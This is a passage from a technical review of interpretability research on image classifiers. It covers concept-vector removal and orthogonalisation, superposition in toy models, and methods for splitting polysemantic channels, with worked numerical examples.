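In the ResNet18, birds of the second class scored high on the green-box vector even when their pictures contained no box. Projecting out the vector therefore pushed them towards the first class.

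This overlap is more likely to come from the training than from the choice of images, because Bareeva and colleagues fitted the vector to pairs of pictures that differed only in the box, except where the box hid part of the bird. In training, the network learned that a green box means the second class, so it probably came to represent the box partly as evidence for that class. This is a real failure of separation, although the experimenters built the data to produce it. The skin-lesion results are harder to interpret, because some of the damage may come from an inaccurate vector. The fitted vector for reflections had a cosine of only 0.62 with the actual change in activations, compared with 0.82 for the green box.

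Bareeva and colleagues avoided most of the damage by removing the vector only from images where a classifier detected the artifact. This brought the ResNet18 back to 97.6% on clean birds. Selective removal does not separate the concepts, because images with the artifact can still lose other information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found the same side effect in other linear methods of removing concepts.

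### Making the vectors perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues tried to reduce such damage by changing the vectors and leaving the network unchanged. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits, and others to recognise 50 classes of synthetic birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. They correlated beak type with tail type in the birds, so that 70% of those with a given beak had one particular tail and the other 30% were split equally between two other tails. They then fitted vectors in the last convolutional layer for the 40 CelebA attributes and for the types of beak, eye, foot, tail and wing.

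For each concept i, they measured orthogonality as

Oᵢ = 1 − average of |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)| over all other concepts j

This is 1 if the vector cᵢ is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if they all lie along the same line. They started from pattern-CAVs, the difference-of-averages vectors described in the first section, and adjusted all of them together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between them. L_CAV keeps the vectors close to how the activations depend on the labels, and the second term adds up the squared cosines between different concepts, counting each pair twice. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.6, the second term is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

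After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so in both networks and on both datasets. Detection became only slightly worse, with AUC usually rising at first and then settling just below its starting value. The change varied by concept. In the VGG16 trained on CelebA, "pale skin" improved most and "young" declined most. In a separate run that started from random vectors, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave both perpendicular vectors and good detection, but much larger values made AUC fall sharply.

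Erogullari and colleagues then edited activations with a new set of vectors, fitted in a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a portrait into a code and generates a portrait from that code. Adding the original "necktie" vector to the code produced a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. The perpendicular version added the necktie and changed the face much less. The only evidence for this is a few example portraits.

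They measured removal on a full test set. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and trained a VGG16 on the result. They also added a white box to 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp, and did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector with P-ClArC helped only slightly on those images and significantly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both kinds of image.

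The way the original vector was fitted explains much of this difference. The white box is 40 percentage points more common in images with a timestamp, so the difference of averages includes 40% of the box's vector. It also includes much of the vector for blond hair. Even if only a tenth of all the portraits showed blond hair, about 90% of the portraits with a timestamp would. Projecting out this vector therefore also suppresses blond hair, the feature the network has to recognise. The perpendicular version leaves out most of these additions.

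Successfully removing the timestamp is better evidence that the network separates the two concepts than any angle between their directions, because it shows that the network can lose most of the timestamp's effect and still recognise blond hair. Removing the green box from the ResNet18 would probably not work as well. If that network represents the box partly as evidence for the second class, removing a vector perpendicular to that class would leave part of the box's effect in place.

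### One layer, several angles

Erogullari and colleagues adjusted the vectors without changing the activations. One layer can therefore have both overlapping and perpendicular vectors for the same concepts, and the angle between them depends partly on the fitting method. The two-channel example shows how much the angle can vary. Each pair in this table identifies stripes and red without error in all four images, given suitable thresholds.

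| Vector for stripes | Vector for red | Cosine | Which vector responds to the other concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | Both |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | Only the one for stripes |
| (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) | −0.6 | Neither |

The pair with no entanglement is not the perpendicular one. All three pairs rank the images perfectly, so AUROC cannot distinguish them. A stricter check would compare birds with the same beak and different tails, to see whether the beak vector's output changes with the tail.

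Perpendicular vectors are also easy to find when a layer has many more channels than there are concepts, which Erogullari and colleagues state as an assumption of their method. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so 40 vectors have 20,480 adjustable weights, and only 780 pairs must be perpendicular. The adjustments can also be small. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 become perpendicular if each turns by about 18 degrees, and each keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction. Finding 40 perpendicular vectors that detect their concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network stores those concepts at right angles.

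### Unfamiliar activations and spare copies

An edit can produce activations that no photograph would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural activations of two channels fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that swapping single channels between natural activations will eventually produce activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the channels. It also reports shifts away from natural activations in language models under three common kinds of intervention.

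Some of these shifts are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In the disc example, a later unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5) is 0 for every natural activation, because a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 1.42 for those activations. At (1, 1) it gives 0.5. If that unit feeds a class score, the edit changes the prediction through a unit that is never active on real images.

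The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in language models, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds under several kinds of replacement.

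Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which an edit has no effect even though the network uses the concept. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one changes nothing. Likewise, if two channels have activations a₁ = a₂ = 1 for a dog and the class score is min(1, a₁ + a₂), removing one channel leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selective channels could disagree because they rely on removing one channel at a time.

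Retraining can hide an effect too, because the remaining channels can learn to replace the removed ones. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed groups of neurons from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained the rest for 20 rounds. Accuracy recovered except when the neurons with the largest weights were removed, in which case it ended at chance. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues did not retrain their networks, and both removed channels in groups as well as singly, so their results are less exposed to these problems. But Bau and colleagues ranked channels by the damage from removing each one alone, which can miss a pair that matters only when both are removed.

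## Superposition: more concepts than channels

The experiments so far involved fewer concepts than channels. The CelebA study, for example, fitted 40 concept vectors in a layer with 512 channels, where perpendicular vectors are easy to find. But a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object could use many thousands of colours, textures, parts and shapes, and 512 channels allow only 512 perpendicular directions. If the layer stores more than 512 concepts, some directions must overlap and some channels must respond to several concepts. The separate and channel-aligned claims would then be false for at least some concepts, however the network was trained.

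The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has channels. It assumes, as in the first section, that each concept adds its own encoding direction to the activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis on small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### Why overlap can be cheap

For n directions in d dimensions, with n greater than d, the largest overlap between any two cannot be smaller than the Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give as

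largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in a set. For the 1,197 concepts in Broden and 512 channels, the bound is 0.033, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. With 100,000 concepts, it rises only to 0.044.

This is a lower limit, which an actual set of directions may not reach. But random directions are fairly close to perpendicular. The chance that the cosine between two of them falls outside the range −ε to ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). For d = 512 and ε = 0.3, that is about 2 in 10 billion. A set of 100,000 random directions has about 5 billion pairs, so on average fewer than one pair falls outside the range, which means some sets have no such pair. A layer with 512 channels therefore has room for 100,000 directions that are all within 18 degrees of perpendicular to one another.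 For a fixed ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of channels.

Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are present at once. If k other concepts are present at full strength along random directions, together they typically change a readout by about √(k/512). That is 0.1 for five concepts and about 1 for 500, which is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if each concept is rare. Elhage and colleagues think this is realistic for images, since most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head.

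### Three concepts in two channels

The smallest symmetrical case has three directions at 120 degrees to one another. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, red adds (1, 0) to the activations, green adds (−1/2, √3/2) and blue adds (−1/2, −√3/2). The table shows the projections onto the three directions.

| Colours present | Activation vector | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
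| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one colour present, a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). With two colours, only the values for those colours are positive after the ReLU, but each is half what it should be. With all three, the layer's activations are the same as when there is no colour.

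Unequal amounts cause another error. If red is present at full strength and green at half strength, the projections are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the ReLU outputs zero for green. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, the activation vector still determines the amounts as long as at most two colours are present, but recovering them takes a more elaborate decoder than one ReLU per colour. If all three colours can be present, no decoder can always recover the amounts, because different mixtures can give the same vector. For example, a dark red with the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give (1/3, 0).

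If each colour is either absent or at full strength, the linear claim holds as long as no more than two appear together, because a threshold of 0.25 on each projection detects them without error. The separate claim fails, because a readout for red that gave zero for both green and blue would have to be perpendicular to both directions. Those directions span the whole plane, so the only such vector is zero. The readout (1, 0.58) gives zero for green but −1 for blue, which is twice the interference from blue in the projection onto red (−0.5).

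### What the toy models learn

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements. Their data are lists of n numbers, each standing for the amount of one concept. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into d dimensions and tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the concept directions wᵢ, and b holds one adjustable constant per concept. Training minimises

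L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. It stands for how much a real network would gain from representing that concept well.

Without the ReLU, a network with d dimensions stores only the d most important concepts at any level of sparsity, but with the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In a model with five concepts and two dimensions, when all five concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four concepts as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

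The loss for inputs with a single concept explains this. If only concept i is present, at strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The first term penalises a wrong reading of the concept that is present, and the sum penalises false readings of those that are absent. If two directions form an angle of more than 90 degrees, their dot product is negative, the ReLU removes it, and the overlap costs nothing. A negative constant bⱼ can also remove a small positive overlap, but it weakens genuine readings too.

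The pentagon needs such constants because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring concepts are present together, projecting onto one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). If the two concepts are 144 degrees apart, the projection falls to 0.19, so the readout nearly misses a concept that is present at full strength.

### From dedicated dimensions to shared ones

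The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two concepts and one dimension. Suppose each concept is absent or present at strength 1, independently and with probability p. The network can keep the first concept and always output 0 for the second, which gives an average loss of I₂p. Or it can store them in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. The second method fails only when both concepts are present and cancel out, so its average loss is (I₁ + I₂)p².

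If the second concept is the less important one, sharing is better when

p < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

The threshold is 1/2 when the two concepts are equally important and 1/11 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. A less important concept therefore has to be rarer before sharing is worthwhile.

The best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they saw similar jumps in trained networks. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-concept model exactly, without the constants b. But when he let the weights take any value, some transitions were gradual, and when both concepts were common and important, the best solution gave them nearly the same direction.

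*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related model with a quadratic loss. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, concepts in this model share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate a quantity, is above 3. A concept that is simply present or absent meets this condition if it appears in fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%, so even a fairly common concept could qualify. This threshold applies only to this model.

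Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much superposition can lower the loss when the ReLU is replaced by an odd power, t^q, and all concepts are equally important. They measure the reduction relative to a network that always outputs zero. Without superposition, or with a purely linear readout, a network with d dimensions can reduce the loss by an amount of order pd at most. With superposition, the reduction is of order pd^q once concepts are rare enough that p falls below about d^(−q). For 10 dimensions, q = 3 and p = 0.001, this reduction is a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors. When concepts are common, superposition increases the reduction by at most a constant factor.

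This confirms that superposition helps through the combination of rare concepts and a non-linear readout. But the theorem requires more than d^q concepts, which is over 134 million for 512 channels and q = 3. It therefore describes far more concepts per channel than one would expect in an ordinary image classifier.

### Which concepts overlap

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each concept gets:

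Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes concept i itself. A concept perpendicular to all the others gets a full dimension if its vector has length 1. Each concept in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and each in the 120-degree arrangement gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. In models with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, the values clustered around fractions like these, because the concepts had formed small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces.

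*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this pattern. When the shares add up to the full number of dimensions, each concept lies entirely within one of a set of perpendicular subspaces and can interfere only with concepts in the same one. If image networks behaved this way and the subspaces were small, most pairs of concepts would not interfere. But the theorem doesn't require small subspaces, and a single one could fill the whole layer.

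The arrangement of concepts depends on which ones occur together. In the toy models, concepts that always appeared together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side or merged into one. Concepts that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions. One model had 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 concepts, and the concepts in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, even though the layer held twice as many concepts as dimensions.

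This limits what the angle measurements in the earlier sections can show. A researcher who tested only one of those sets would find perpendicular directions and might conclude that the layer had no superposition. Likewise, a layer could have perpendicular directions for a few dozen facial attributes and still be in superposition, because those directions may overlap with the directions for concepts that never occur in portraits.

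### Mixed and dedicated channels in the same layer

The model above has no ReLU on its d hidden values, so rotating them changes nothing and its channels have no special status. To study individual channels, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there too, and trained models with 10 concepts and five channels. When concepts were present at least half the time, each channel represented a single concept. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important concepts each had their own channel, and the next three shared the other two. Below about 4%, each of the 10 concepts used a different one of the 10 possible pairs of channels. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may be less orderly.

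A larger version had to calculate the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 channels. As the inputs became rarer, mixed channels appeared alongside dedicated ones, and when each input was present only 0.1% of the time, every channel was mixed. Many had a large weight for one main concept and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a channel come almost entirely from its main concept, so it would seem dedicated to anyone who looked only at its top images.

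### What this says about image networks

The toy models prove that training can produce superposition, and that dedicated and mixed channels can form side by side. In InceptionV1, an image network, a larger share of the channels is mixed in later layers. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that this is because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. This explanation fits their toy models, but they did not measure how rare the concepts in InceptionV1 are or how many it stores.

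The toy task's loss also pushes the network to store every concept in the input, because it rewards reconstructing each one in proportion to its importance. A classifier is trained only to predict the right class, so it can discard any concept that does not help. Whether the useful concepts outnumber the channels depends on the particular network and layer.

The evidence from real image networks is indirect. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) predicts that two networks storing the same concepts in different overlapping arrangements will look less alike than they are. In pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and DINO, the measured similarity changed as predicted after sparse autoencoders split the activations into more directions. This result supports the superposition hypothesis only to the extent that the autoencoders find the concepts the networks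 themselves use.

Shi and colleagues also review studies of adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image changes its predicted class. Overlapping directions could explain these examples, since small changes along many directions can add up at one readout. In a toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. But for larger networks, one indirect estimate suggests that training for robustness reduces the number of stored concepts, while another suggests that it can increase the number.

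### Other causes of mixed channels

Mixed channels can occur without superposition, though they are often taken as a sign of it. The simplest example is the earlier 45-degree rotation, where two perpendicular concepts lie at an angle to the axes, so each channel responds to both.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that mixing can also arise by accident, even when there are enough channels for every concept. At the start of training, the random weights make each concept slightly stronger in one channel than in the others. Training amplifies that difference, and a penalty on activations suppresses the weaker channels. If two concepts happen to start strongest in the same channel, both may stay there.

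A rough calculation shows how often two concepts could share a channel. With 256 concepts and 256 channels, there are 32,640 pairs of concepts, each with a 1 in 256 chance of favouring the same channel, which gives about 128 collisions. In about 64 of these, the two weights have opposite signs, so one concept raises the channel and the other lowers it. A ReLU on the output then hides the overlap, and nothing pushes the two concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together. With 4,096 channels, there would be only about four such pairs. The estimate assumes that channels can go negative. A ReLU on the channel itself would erase the concept that lowers it, so the estimate does not carry over directly to most convolutional layers.

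The starting values can also reduce mixing. In another toy task, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting training with negative constants produced more single-concept channels without raising the loss, even when concepts outnumbered channels. A trained network can therefore mix concepts more than its task requires.

Random noise during training is another possible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that dropout encourages a network to spread each concept over several channels for redundancy. Concepts may also overlap because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which a language model may arrange in a circle to represent their order. An image network could arrange colours in a similar circle, and the angles between them would then reflect how the hues relate rather than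 a shortage of channels.

### Counting directions

To distinguish these causes, we need to check whether the layer has more independently usable directions than dimensions. Measuring angles can't distinguish them, because the accidental pairs above point in exactly opposite directions even when most channels are idle.

| Cause of the mixing | Do concept directions overlap? | Can a rotation give every concept its own channel? | More usable directions than dimensions? |
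|---|---|---|---|
| Too many concepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpendicular concepts at an angle to the axes | No | Yes | No |
| Accident of initialisation | Sometimes | Not always | No |

Having more concepts than channels demonstrates superposition only if the concepts can vary independently. A single channel that measures brightness can support 99 labels, from "brighter than 1% of images" to "brighter than 99%", but it still stores only one quantity. Similarly, Net2Vec fitted 1,189 probes to a layer with 256 channels, but this does not demonstrate superposition, because many of Broden's concepts occur together or overlap in meaning, and their probes may rely on the same information.

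Whether concepts can be recovered also depends on the decoder. In the first section's one-channel example, each combination of stripes and red gives a different value, so a sufficiently flexible decoder could identify both concepts every time, whether or not they were rare. A fairer test limits the decoder to what the next layer could do in one step, such as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

A purely linear test is too strict, however. Shi and colleagues show that for n independent concepts of equal variance in d dimensions, the fractions of variance that linear readouts explain add up to at most d. If 1,024 such concepts shared 512 channels, the average fraction could not exceed one half, even if a threshold detected every concept almost perfectly. In their example of two rare concepts in one dimension, linear readouts explain half of each concept's variance. With a ReLU, the fraction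 rises to 99% if each concept appears in 1% of inputs.

Finally, "usable" should mean that the network itself uses the direction, so that changing the activations along it changes the output as expected for that concept. Finding more than d such directions would establish superposition, but failing to find them would be less informative, because the concepts beyond the d-th may have no labels. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the mixed channels of a trained network.

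### What superposition leaves standing

If a layer encodes more concepts than it has channels, its concepts are still linear in the sense that each one has an encoding direction. A threshold can also still detect each concept as long as few interfering concepts are present at once, so an accurate probe does not rule out superposition.

The separate claim fails only if it covers all concepts at once. In a layer with 512 channels, a readout for stripes can have zero response to red and to 500 other named concepts, provided the striped direction is not a weighted sum of theirs. But it may be unable to cancel everything else the layer stores. Cancelling the named concepts can even increase the response to others, as happened with blue in the readout that cancelled green. An auditor can therefore check a concept vector against the alternatives that matter for a particular decision, but a vector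 that passes may still respond to concepts nobody tested.

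## Splitting channels that respond to unrelated things

Researchers found mixed channels in real image networks before they built toy models of superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation can show what excites a channel by adjusting an image step by step to raise the channel's activation. Researchers can also generate several such images at once while favouring differences between them. *What are polysemantic neurons?* cites this variant as the reason to think that the channel responds to cats and cars separately, and not to some subtle property they share.

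The network's weights provide a different kind of evidence. A channel in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining channels that detect windows above with channels that detect wheels below. The network then spreads the result over several channels in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs, rather than passing it to another dedicated channel. Olah and colleagues suggest that this frees channels for other uses, and that later layers can still tell dogs and cars apart because they rarely appear together.

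In this case the network had already distinguished cars from dogs before it mixed them. But this doesn't demonstrate superposition, because rotating the axes alone could also spread a car signal over dog channels. These are only a few of the network's channels, which number around 10,000 according to Distill, the journal that published the study.

Later researchers have tried to split mixed channels automatically. A method designed to return parts will usually return some, so we need to check whether the parts come from the network or the method.

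### Clustering a channel's top images

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues used Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1, and 130 ImageNet photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. They averaged each of the 2,048 channels in a late layer, Mixed_7b, over all positions in the image.

For a given channel, the method takes the 100 photographs with the highest values and measures the distances between their activation vectors. It merges the closest photographs into groups, then the closest groups, until the remaining groups are further apart than a set threshold. It then uses k-means to form the same number of groups around central points. It drops photographs that are far from every centre, and groups with fewer than five photographs. The average activation vector of each remaining group, scaled to length 1, becomes a concept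 vector.

Channel 35 responded to apples, sports fields and three pictures of nets. The method returned one vector for apples and one for sports fields, and dropped the nets because there were too few of them. Filtering kept only 52 of the 100 photographs. Channel 16 responded to elliptical shapes, and the method found a single group. Channel 1 responded to underwater scenes, which the method split into scuba divers and other scenes such as coral. With a higher threshold, the two groups merged.

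O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the channels they analysed were mixed to some degree. That share depends on the threshold. Channel 1, for example, counts as mixed at one threshold and pure at another, even though "underwater scene" is a reasonable concept.

Eight people judged the results by picking the odd image out of a set in which the others shared a concept vector. Everyone chose correctly every time, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test used the first eight channels, which rules out cherry-picking. It shows that people recognise the groups, but it doesn't show that the network uses the corresponding directions.

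They also found that a group's images project much more strongly onto their concept vector than onto the channel's axis. This was bound to happen, because the concept vector points along the group's average activation vector, m. The average projection onto any unit vector v is m · v, which is largest when v points along m, whether or not the network uses that direction.

A more informative control would start from random directions. In a late layer of a classifier, photographs of apples probably lie close together regardless of which channel is used to select them. If the top images for a random direction included apples and sports fields, the method would probably separate them as well as it does for a channel. The groups would then reflect how the layer arranges its images and would be little evidence of what one channel encodes.

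### Clustering after a rotation

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, applied the same clustering to new axes. They put the activation vectors of many images side by side in a matrix Φ and factorised it:

Φ = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U, called singular vectors, are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the activations extend along them. For each class, the method then ranks these directions by their effect on the class score.

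In Mixed_7b, the top images for most singular vectors formed a single group, while those for many channels formed two or more. Some singular vectors still responded to unrelated things. One that mattered for "police van" responded to parts of vans and to the chests of dogs, and another to babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Graziani and colleagues split these vectors by clustering, but the resulting directions were no longer perpendicular.

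The singular vectors are a rotated set of axes, so there are no more of them than channels. If they really are less mixed, part of the mixing in the channels comes from the angle of the axes and not from a shortage of channels. This may not hold for other networks. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) rotated a layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, onto its principal components, which are closely related to singular vectors. The top images of each axis became less alike, and their average similarity fell from 36.2 out of 100 for the original channels to 23.4.

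Graziani and colleagues also report that the cosine between a concept vector and any channel's axis was always below 0.5, and conclude that concept vectors are not aligned with channels. But a cosine below 0.5 can still mean considerable alignment. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given axis, and a cosine of 0.5 would put a quarter of the vector's squared length in a single channel.

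Thirty people found the odd image out 88% of the time. Graziani and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the concepts the method finds, which the earlier study did not do. To remove a concept, they zeroed the weights for the largest entries in its vector (204 of 2,048 for one concept). Removing the five most important concepts lowered accuracy on new images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while removing random weights lowered it to 73.4%.

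The network therefore depends more on these channels than on random ones. But the edit removes whole channels, including everything else they encode, so it doesn't test the directions themselves. The method also selected the vectors for their effect on the class scores, so random weights are an easy baseline to beat.

### Following a channel's inputs

A channel might respond to both clocks and cauliflowers because it adds up two sets of inputs, one for each object. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to split channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 without changing the network's output.

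The method first finds channels that are relevant to at least two classes. A channel's contribution to a class score is its activation times the score's gradient with respect to that activation. The channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total contribution in at least 75% of the class's training images. For each of the two classes, the method then calculates how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the relevant channel. If the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the method treats the channel as mixed.

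Channel 1660, for example, was relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two lists had a cosine of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues don't report what share of the layer's channels met both conditions.

The splitting itself is simple algebra. Suppose the channel computes p + q + 0.5e, where p comes from inputs that matter for clocks, q from inputs that matter for cauliflowers, and e from inputs that matter for both. Hesse and colleagues replace it with three channels:

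- clock channel: p + 0.5e
- cauliflower channel: q + 0.5e
- remainder: 0.5e

If no ReLU acts on the parts separately, adding the first two and subtracting the remainder gives p + q + 0.5e again, so the layers above receive the same input as before.

Across all the split channels, on images of the first concept, the new channel for that concept averaged 114% of the original activation and the new channel for the second concept averaged −9%. On images of the second concept, the first concept's channel averaged −21% and the second's averaged 125%. The remainder was close to zero in both cases. These averages come from new images, so the separation isn't merely a fit to the training set, but they exclude images to which the original channel contributed little.

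### Parts that add up to the original

DUNE works without class labels or a remainder. For each channel, Bağcı and colleagues collect the image positions that activate it most. In their main experiment on DINOv2, they kept 400,000 positions per channel, roughly 16% of those sampled, which includes far more than the few strongest examples. At each position, they multiply every incoming value by its weight and scale the resulting list of contributions to length 1. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists and leaves out ambiguous ones.

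Each group becomes a subunit. If an input contributes much more to one group than to the others, its entire weight goes to that group's subunit. If two or more groups share an input, its weight is divided among their subunits. The channel in the example would become two subunits, p + 0.25e and q + 0.25e, which add up to the original without a third.

In one configuration, the clustering split 673 of the DINOv2 layer's 768 channels, or 88%. Bağcı and colleagues adjust the clustering settings to produce a chosen number of subunits, and a smaller minimum group size produces more, so the 88% doesn't measure how many channels are mixed.

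They also divided each channel's weights at random, a control that the image-clustering studies lacked. The table compares two measures. "Top-image similarity" is the average similarity between the activation vectors of a unit's 100 top images. "Prediction from one concept" is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activations on new images and the values predicted from a single named concept.

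| Network | Units | Top-image similarity | Prediction from one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original channels | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DINOv2 | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| DINOv2 | Clusters of activation vectors | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Original channels | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 |

In DINOv2, a random split barely helps, so DUNE's gain must come from real differences between the inputs. Clustering the activation vectors gives the most similar top images, but that similarity is measured in the same space used for the clustering. The clusters do worse than DUNE when a single concept has to predict the unit's activation across all images. The concept vectors that O'Mahony and colleagues built in much the same way may have the same weakness.

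The result is much weaker for ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. A subunit's top images are over three times as similar to one another as an original channel's, but a single concept predicts the subunit's activations hardly any better than the channel's. Someone who inspected only the top images would conclude that the split had worked.

### Do later layers see the parts?

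Both methods that trace a channel's inputs have an advantage over clustering images because they use the network's own weights. If they show that clocks and cauliflowers activate a channel through different inputs, that difference exists in the network itself. But different inputs don't prove that the channel mixes unrelated concepts. An "animal" channel could collect evidence from a dog channel and a bird channel, and its inputs would then differ completely between dogs and birds even though it detects one concept. Hesse and colleagues reduced the risk of mistaking such a channel for a mixed one by checking that nearly all the pairs of classes below their cut-off were also far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

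Later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so a clock and a cauliflower that raise the channel equally have the same effect on them unless other channels differ. Each subunit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's channels, so a split shows which concepts the previous layer keeps apart, but it can't show that the layer being split stores additional directions.

Bağcı and colleagues showed that a channel's parts can carry different information. They applied DUNE inside LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and found the subunits that supported a "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" Setting all of these subunits to zero removed the object from 69% of captions but kept only 56% of the other objects mentioned. A strong edit to the original channels did worse on both measures, removing the object from 55% of captions and keeping 41% of the other objects.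 The experiment didn't involve a convolutional layer.

### Training a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder treats the whole layer at once. It rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the amount of direction i, which is zero or positive. Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping most of the amounts at zero. One common way is to minimise

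‖x − b − Σ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where every dᵢ has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary usually contains several times as many directions as the layer has channels.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such dictionaries on five early layers, with two to eight directions per channel. Earlier researchers had found channels in layer mixed3b that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no channel. Gorton tested the dictionary on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some of its directions matched the known curve channels, and others detected curves at the missing orientations.

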